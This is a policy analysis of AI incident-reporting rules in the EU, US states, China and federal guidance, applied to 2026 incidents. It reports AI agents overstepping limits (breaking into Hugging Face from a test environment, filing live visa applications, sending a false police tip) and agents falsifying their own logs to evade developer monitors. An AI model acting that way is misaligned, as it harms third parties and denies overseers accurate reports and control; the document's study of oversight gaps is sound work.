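In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla, which had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, according to *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). In October the agency sent Tesla formal questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (NHTSA, 2025). The deadline runs from the day Tesla learned of a crash, so a long gap does not prove a violation. To determine whether Tesla missed the deadline, NHTSA needs the company's internal records, which the crash reports don't contain.

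In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to have outsiders verify the reports. The agency refused because verification would delay reports that are meant to arrive while evidence is fresh. Instead, it looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This works for cars because a serious crash usually leaves a wreck and witnesses. The same approach would miss much more if applied to hiring programs, because wrongly rejecting an applicant leaves no such evidence.

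### The missing denominator

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far they drive. Suppose two companies each report 40 crashes in a year, but one company's cars drove 10 million miles and the other's drove 100 million:

40 crashes ÷ 10 million miles = 4 crashes per million miles

40 crashes ÷ 100 million miles = 0.4 crashes per million miles

The first company's crash rate is ten times the second's, but they look the same in NHTSA's data because it doesn't include mileage, the denominator needed to calculate the rate.

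The first published figures, reported in Fleet Management Weekly's *NHTSA Releases Initial ADAS Crash Data*, covered 392 crashes involving vehicles with driver assistance between July 2021 and May 2022. Tesla accounted for 273, Honda for 90 and Subaru for 10. These counts could easily mislead, and NHTSA warned at the time that they could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety, partly because it did not know how many miles each manufacturer's vehicles had driven.

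Mileage alone would not make the comparison fair, because companies differ in how many crashes they notice. The number of reports depends on three things:

Reported crashes = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about

Two carmakers whose cars drive the same distance and have 100 reportable crashes each could still report very different totals. If one receives data automatically from its cars, it might learn of 90 crashes, while the other, which relies on owners to call, might learn of 30. The first would look three times as dangerous, although the cars are equally safe. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

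Automatic reporting can miss the most severe crashes, which are the most important to report. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office says that Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla would still have to report these crashes if it learned of them from the police or a lawyer.

The missing mileage also makes trends hard to interpret. Wiacek found 148 crashes of light vehicles with automated driving systems in 2022, 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. Companies put many more driverless cars on the road over the same period, so these counts can't show whether the crash rate per mile rose or fell.

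The counts are also of little help in determining fault. In about 60% of the crashes while the automated system was driving, the car was standing still. In 97% of the rear-end collisions Wiacek examined, another vehicle ran into the automated one. These figures seem to favour the automated cars, though a car that stops where human drivers don't expect it to might help cause the crash.

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order's reporting requirements. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That is a fair defence given the order's original purpose, since several similar crashes can point to a defect whatever the total mileage. But the public and legislators also want to know whether automated cars are becoming safer, and crash reports without mileage can't show this. Fleet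 operators already track their mileage, so a monthly total would probably be easy for them to report.

The order covers only crashes, so some dangerous events are never counted. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers in a letter that driverless cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Blocking an ambulance can lead to a death even if there is no crash. Two months before the letter, NHTSA had refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

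The EU's high-risk rules also won't routinely give regulators the number of people a system has assessed, which they need to calculate a complaint rate. Fifty complaints about a hiring program would be a rate of 5% if it assessed 1,000 people, but 0.005% if it assessed a million. An impact assessment includes how often the deployer plans to use the system, but not how many people it actually assessed. Regulators could count them from the deployer's logs if they request the logs before the deployer deletes them.

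### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI decisions. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027.

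The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. Deployers must keep records of their compliance for three years. The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General.

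Colorado will thus send information mostly to the person affected, while the EU will send more of it to regulators. A rejected tenant in Denver may get a more useful explanation than the EU's database could offer. But one tenant can't see whether the same tool rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones, and the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate and report that. The Attorney General would have to suspect a problem before asking for the records. New York City, by contrast, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

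### Governments' lists of their own AI

Governments also deploy AI, and some publish inventories of their uses. A 2020 executive order told most US federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had given complete information on every use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. Some agencies had listed software that was not AI.

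The Trump administration kept the inventories in 2025 and told agencies to identify high-impact uses, such as those that affect people's rights or access to services. This should help readers find the most important entries, but it will not reveal a system that an agency forgot to list.

The UK did worse at first. The government made its transparency standard for algorithmic tools compulsory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 published records by January 2025. The register therefore gave the false impression that the British state hardly used AI.

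Government agencies have less reason than companies to hide their software from competitors, so many of these gaps are probably administrative. An official may not know that a supplier has added AI to a program the department bought years ago, or may not think a scoring tool counts as AI. Checking an inventory against purchasing records would catch some omissions. The EU will need a similar check for its database, because a public authority can register only the systems it knows are high-risk.

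## When must an AI incident be reported, and to whom?

Logs and inventories cover AI systems in ordinary use. Governments need to hear about incidents sooner, and the law has to define what counts as one. The EU, China and three US states define incidents differently. If thieves stole the weights of a leading model, a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to tell the AI Office. California law wouldn't require the developer to report the theft unless it led to a death or an injury.

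The table compares the rules as of 4 December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Reportable event | Who reports | Deadline and start of the clock | Recipient | Contents | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | Developer | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or an infringement across several countries | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Not listed in the Act; the Commission has drafted a template | First report may be incomplete; developer must investigate |
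| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Commitment 9 of the Code | "Serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | Developer | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, response, root cause | Code: update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
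| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | All frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Optional amended report |
| New York RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | All frontier developers | 72 hours from determining that it happened or having reason to believe so | DIGIT, the new state office | Close to California's | No fixed schedule |
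| Illinois SB 315 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developers | Appears to be 72 hours, as in New York | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Appears close to New York's | No fixed schedule |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Network operators | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure, in practice from discovery | Provincial cyberspace administration; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Operator, time, place, type, severity, harm, measures taken | Full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident |
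| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content, or users breaking the law with the service | Service provider | No number of days | "Relevant" authorities | Not specified | None specified |
| US federal guidance | "Control incident" or near miss | Voluntary | None binding | NIST and the NSA | The unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them | None binding |

### Serious incidents in the EU

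The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" broadens this to include harm from decisions people make using an AI system's output. In draft guidelines from September 2025, the Commission gave the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The developer would have to report the harm to the patient even though the doctor made the decision. The American laws have no equivalent to the fundamental-rights outcome, which could cover a hiring program that illegally rejects women, even if the software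 works as designed.

Under Article 73, a developer must report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The outer limit is 15 days, which can start before the developer knows about the incident, because the period runs from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If a hospital notices a serious incident on 1 June and tells the developer on 10 June, the developer may have only six days left. To prevent such delays, the Act requires deployers to inform the developer immediately.

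The developer must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A developer that wants to patch a dangerous fault at once therefore has good reason to report first. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, as they do for medical devices, Article 73 adds only the duty to report fundamental-rights breaches.

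Developers of high-risk systems don't have to report until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55, which covers the largest models, already binds their developers. It requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code turns that into deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
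| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a fundamental-rights breach | 15 days |

A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because officials can still do something about a stolen model or a spreading attack, while a death has already happened. The developer doesn't need proof that its model was involved before it reports, only a reasonable likelihood.

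Under the Code, signatories should also look for incidents by following police and media reports, social media and research papers, and by making it easy for users and deployers to contact them. This partly addresses the problem that a developer with poor monitoring has little to report. Their incident reports should cover more than any of the American forms require, including which safeguards failed and any pattern of near misses the developer had seen beforehand.

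### Critical safety incidents in the US states

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

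Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so it is the closest California comes to requiring reports of near misses. It is also the hardest to apply. A model may delete a log file to conceal what it did or as routine cleanup. The developer has to decide which, and then whether the episode has any bearing on the risk of a catastrophe. A company reluctant to report could use either judgment to justify not reporting.

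New York uses nearly the same categories but a much shorter deadline. The bigger difference may be when the reporting period starts. Suppose a developer finds suspicious logs on 1 March that give it reason to believe an incident has occurred, and confirms the incident on 20 March. Its New York report would be due by 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 20 March and so has until 4 April to report it. Illinois appears to follow New York, though a company should check the enacted wording before using one procedure for both states.

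These forms are short and easy to fill in. California asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved a model in internal use. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the state's system. Their reports could reveal incidents a developer has missed, but outsiders will rarely know enough to show that an event meets the definition. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports.

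### China's four-hour deadline

China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from cybersecurity rules that were not written specifically for AI. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, network operators must report incidents that damage networks, systems or data and harm the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error or a software defect, so an incident in which an AI agent destroys a database could qualify.

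The measures sort incidents into four grades, and the duty to report starts at the second lowest, "relatively major". An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or leaks the personal data of more than a million people. Most companies then have four hours to report it. They can send the basic facts first and add the cause later. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, they must send a full account of its causes, the damage, who was responsible and what they have changed.

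China's generative AI measures also require a provider that finds its service producing illegal content to stop it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must report users who break the law with the service as well. It must therefore report a chatbot's banned political output even if few people see it. An agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage probably falls outside both sets of rules.

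### The October 2026 federal guidance

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents of this kind. On 16 October 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The document uses the terms "SI" agents and "SI control incidents" because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

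NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Those limits can be explicit, such as a blocked website, or implicit, but they must serve to keep the agent under human oversight or define its task. Nobody outside the company has to be affected, so the definition covers many events that SB 53 leaves out, including an agent that breaks out of a test environment and harms no one.

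A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident is caused by the AI system itself. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. If criminals steal customer records from an AI developer, that is only a cybersecurity incident. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it was told to leave alone, that may be a control incident even though there was no break-in.

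An action doesn't count as "uninstructed" if the agent's operator or an attacker directed it. For example, if an agent obeys a command that someone hid on a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. This separates attacks from failures of the agent itself, which should make the reports more useful to researchers. It also means a company may have to work out why an agent acted before it can classify the incident. The agencies leave severity scoring for future work, so each company also has to decide for itself what "significant" means.

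After an incident, companies should first meet any legal duty to report. They should then voluntarily report incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre (formerly CAISI, now CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. Companies should also keep the evidence, including the model's weights, time-stamped logs and the actions their controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them.

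Slides from a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The October practices encourage information sharing but add no duty to report incidents. National Law Review expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. This prediction by lawyers is plausible because a court deciding what a careful developer would have done has few other official documents to consult.

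SB 53 might eventually give federal guidance more weight. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of a state report, if the federal standard is at least as strict. A voluntary document with no binding deadline would be unlikely to qualify.

### Is there a federal reporting process yet?

The White House has demanded incident reports but, as of 4 December 2026, has not announced a process for submitting them. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a way for companies to report.

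The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. But their first formal meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that two days later the chairman, Jay Clayton, cited an incident at Anthropic as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

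By 12 November the task force had moved from threats towards incentives. Michael said work with companies on reporting protocols was continuing, and officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover auditors, board committees and internal controls, but include no date for a reporting process.

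The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. The deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the count starts from its creation on 4 October, or 12 February if it starts from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter. Until then, "immediately" has no defined number of hours, and developers have no official list of what to include in a report.

A general federal rule for reporting cyber incidents is also unfinished. Under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, critical infrastructure organisations will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CIRCIA focuses on the organisation that suffers the incident, so a hospital attacked by an AI agent might have to report it while the agent's developer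 does not.

### An example: altered records and no injury

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the EU Code and sells its model in Europe. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, it learns that one of its agents has altered records at a logistics firm in Germany. Nobody told the agent to do this, and the incident causes no injuries.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | Deadline if it must |
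|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and the Code | Arguable; depends largely on the word "property" | Saturday 16 January for a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise Tuesday 26 January |
| New York | No, unless the agent deceived the developer | Thursday 14 January, 09:00 |
| Illinois | Probably the same as New York | Probably Thursday 14 January, 09:00 |
| California | No, unless the agent deceived the developer | Tuesday 26 January |
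| EU Article 73 | No, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet | None |
| China | No, because the damage is in Germany | None |
| US federal guidance | No, but this looks like a control incident, so it should | None |

On these facts, no rule clearly requires the developer to report. The EU's rules come closest. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but its deadlines apply to "serious incidents", and the Act's definition of that term doesn't mention breaches. To qualify, the altered records would have to count as one of the four outcomes in the definition, most obviously serious harm to property.

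Records might not count as property. German civil law defines a "thing" as a physical object, and the Act mentions property alongside the environment, which suggests physical damage. But EU courts don't have to follow German definitions when they interpret EU law. The Code also lists cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, which would make little sense if damage to data hardly ever counted. The argument for counting records as property seems stronger, but the developer would still have to decide whether the harm was "serious". A few changed delivery addresses probably wouldn't be serious, but the loss of the firm's whole order book might be.

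If the records contain personal data, the developer might have to report anyway, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The German firm would also have to notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the change, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, because EU law treats unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach. A cautious developer would send the AI Office a short first report by Saturday and fill in the details later.

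Suppose that at 15:00 on Wednesday investigators find that the agent had falsified its own logs to avoid detection by the developer's monitors. That might count as deception under the state laws if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's 72 hours would then run from that discovery until 15:00 on Saturday, and California's deadline would be 28 January.

Neither SB 53 nor the Code's reporting commitment requires the developer to tell the German firm, because reports under both go to public authorities. The federal guidance asks developers to notify those whose systems an agent has compromised, but this is voluntary. The firm could therefore keep shipping goods based on the altered records while the developer's lawyers work out what counts as "property".

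## Did the reporting rules catch the incidents of 2026?

The agent at the German logistics firm is invented, but real agents caused similar trouble in 2026, and the reporting rules caught little of it. OpenAI's agents caused the first two incidents in the table, and Anthropic's models caused the other two.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Whom the developer told | Duty to report |
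|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | European Commission | EU: probably. California: no, according to state officials |
| An agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | June | By October | By October | OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU | EU: arguable. California and Australia: none apparent |
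| A model filed 20 real visa applications | May and August | By October | October | US government | None apparent |
| A model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | October | Philadelphia police, in early October | None apparent |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and stopped it on its own, as KQED reports. Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, the public learned that the agents were OpenAI's.

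Anthropic's visa incident did less damage. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but submitted incomplete applications on the State Department's live website. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the false tip.

None of the four incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so most of SB 53 does not apply. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. The visa applications look like a "control incident" under the federal guidance, but that guidance is voluntary and came out after Anthropic had disclosed the applications. Australia had no binding incident rules for AI developers. Its data breach law requires the organisation that holds personal information to report a breach that is likely to cause serious harm,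 so any duty to report over the Medicare files would probably have fallen on the government.

### Why California and the EU treated the breach differently

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

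Only SB 53's deception category could have applied to the breach. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against each part of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to complete their task. The exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably didn't apply, because the breach happened during an evaluation with a different purpose. The hardest part to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

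Outside investigators reported in late August, two weeks after Snow spoke, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue. California's reading is still defensible, because the law also requires evidence of catastrophic risk. But hundreds of agents attacked a company together, and some hid their actions from their developer, which is close to what the category seems designed to cover.

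SB 53 may also not apply because it covers incidents involving frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public information does not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible passed that threshold, according to *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). LawAI recommends extending the reporting duty to any foundation model that a frontier developer builds.

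The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the cyber incident (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, had informed them before disclosing the incidents publicly (The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

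### A definition written for other products

EU law did not clearly require even that notification. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published in the online legal publication Lawfare, Herbosch (2026) traces the problem to the order in which legislators wrote the EU AI Act. They began with AI systems built for a particular purpose, such as reading medical scans, and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. They did not adapt the definition of a serious incident, so it is still based on the kinds of harm a faulty product causes. A model that breaks into a company's servers during a test may cause none of these harms, unless damage to data counts as harm to property.

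The Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches among the serious incidents involving these models and give a model copying out its own weights as an example. Herbosch infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which lists such breaches too.

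Another difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said the internal model behind most of the attack was not intended for release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Herbosch argues that Sol's role could make the whole event reportable, because the Act covers indirect involvement. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident.

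Companies may already be using this room for interpretation. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI says its agents used the site for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal incident report. This suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

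Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report this either. But ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirming on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report. His on-the-record statement is better evidence. He wouldn't say when the report arrived, though, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the press had the story.

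By 1 September the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI developers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such attacks.

### Ten earlier incidents

Researchers had warned about several of these gaps before most of the incidents happened. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote their own eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response, drawing on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance. In April they applied the criteria to ten documented incidents to see whether each would have triggered a response, at which step and on what evidence. They then changed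 details, such as the number of countries affected, to find out when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries should coordinate | State-sponsored hacking with AI; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; false stories planted in AI training data |
| Alert: share information | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
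| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement; military targeting; a company's failure to warn police about a user |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played an obvious part. The decisions to escalate the deepfakes and the cases of psychological harm look less secure. The study says each set passed the severity test because its incidents were grouped together, but it also says neither group reached the required level in any single category of harm. Both results therefore seem to rest on the researchers' judgement.

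Gomez and colleagues used what they learned from the ten incidents to examine SB 53 and the EU Act, and identified four design patterns that lead these laws to miss incidents. They did not test the incidents against the laws themselves.

The pattern most relevant to 2026 is that rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. Public health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, including smallpox, for which a single case triggers an international notification.

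The laws also judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Any one of them might look too minor to report, but together they amount to a severe harm. EU finance rules make banks treat computer failures that share a cause as one incident, and AI incident rules could do the same.

Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are clear, but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall well below them. The finance rules set lower thresholds that a company can check, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

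Finally, some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A regulator would learn little from continual reports of this, but would miss the problem if it were never reported. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and requiring a report when the rate rises above it, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to count.

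### Which reforms would have helped?

The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research organisation GovAI. The table compares the brief's seven recommendations with the events of 2026.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
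|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials might have heard in May about unusual activity at OpenAI |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and response |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Hugging Face might have learned sooner who had attacked it |
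| Specify what data developers must keep | Anthropic would be sure to have July's records when it found the false tip in September |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI might have reported RubyGems |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test environments sooner |

The first two matter most, because an investigation can't start until someone reports the event. Mission Local says OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A near-miss report then would have given officials a reason to ask about it. The report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had the same information and continued testing, but the company would have had to explain that decision to someone outside.

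The case for independent investigation is also strong. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face breach, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The groups agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A public investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew in May. LawAI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony and bring in outside experts, and requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years.

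LawAI would also replace SB 53's harm tests with events a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety or national security. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The false police tip would probably qualify only if Anthropic considered it important to public safety. It should, because a false tip can send armed officers to somebody's home.

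OpenAI's own proposal is narrower. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the breach that had embarrassed OpenAI, but not the visa applications or the police tip.

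### Would a 48-hour deadline help?

Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that California cut its deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand what companies must report. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting", according to CalMatters.

The shorter deadline would have made little difference in 2026. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip, then told the police within days or at most a few weeks. A 48-hour deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the delay in telling the police. To speed up detection, California would need something like LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, without which a tighter deadline gives companies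 a slight incentive not to look for them.

Speed matters when an attack is still going on or someone has just stolen a model. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would distract from the emergency. They would allow more time for events like the Hugging Face breach. NHTSA dropped its one-day deadline for crash reports partly because its staff often took days to follow up, so California should make sure it has staff to read reports on weekends before it requires companies to file them then.

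### Should a company's report be usable against it?

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. After California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, other developers' lawyers may now advise them to report as little as the law allows.

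A reporting safe harbour limits how a company's own report can be used against it. The best-known example is in aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally may not use the reports for enforcement. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

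NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots supports a safe harbour for AI near misses, with some caution. Pilots use the system because they might otherwise lose their livelihoods over an honest mistake that nobody else saw. AI developers have similar reasons to stay quiet about an agent that nearly escaped. But NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, and readers would immediately know which one had reported 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Aviation also has public investigators who examine serious accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information. A safe harbour modelled on aviation's would protect a developer that reported a close call, but not one whose agents had already broken into another company.

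The closest equivalent to the aviation system might be a confidential channel for engineers. They often see a problem first and, like pilots, can lose their jobs over it.

Herbosch proposes a softer version for the EU. The Code already says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could add that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them rather than penalizing them. This would not require new legislation, but a promise in guidance would reassure companies' lawyers less than a rule would.

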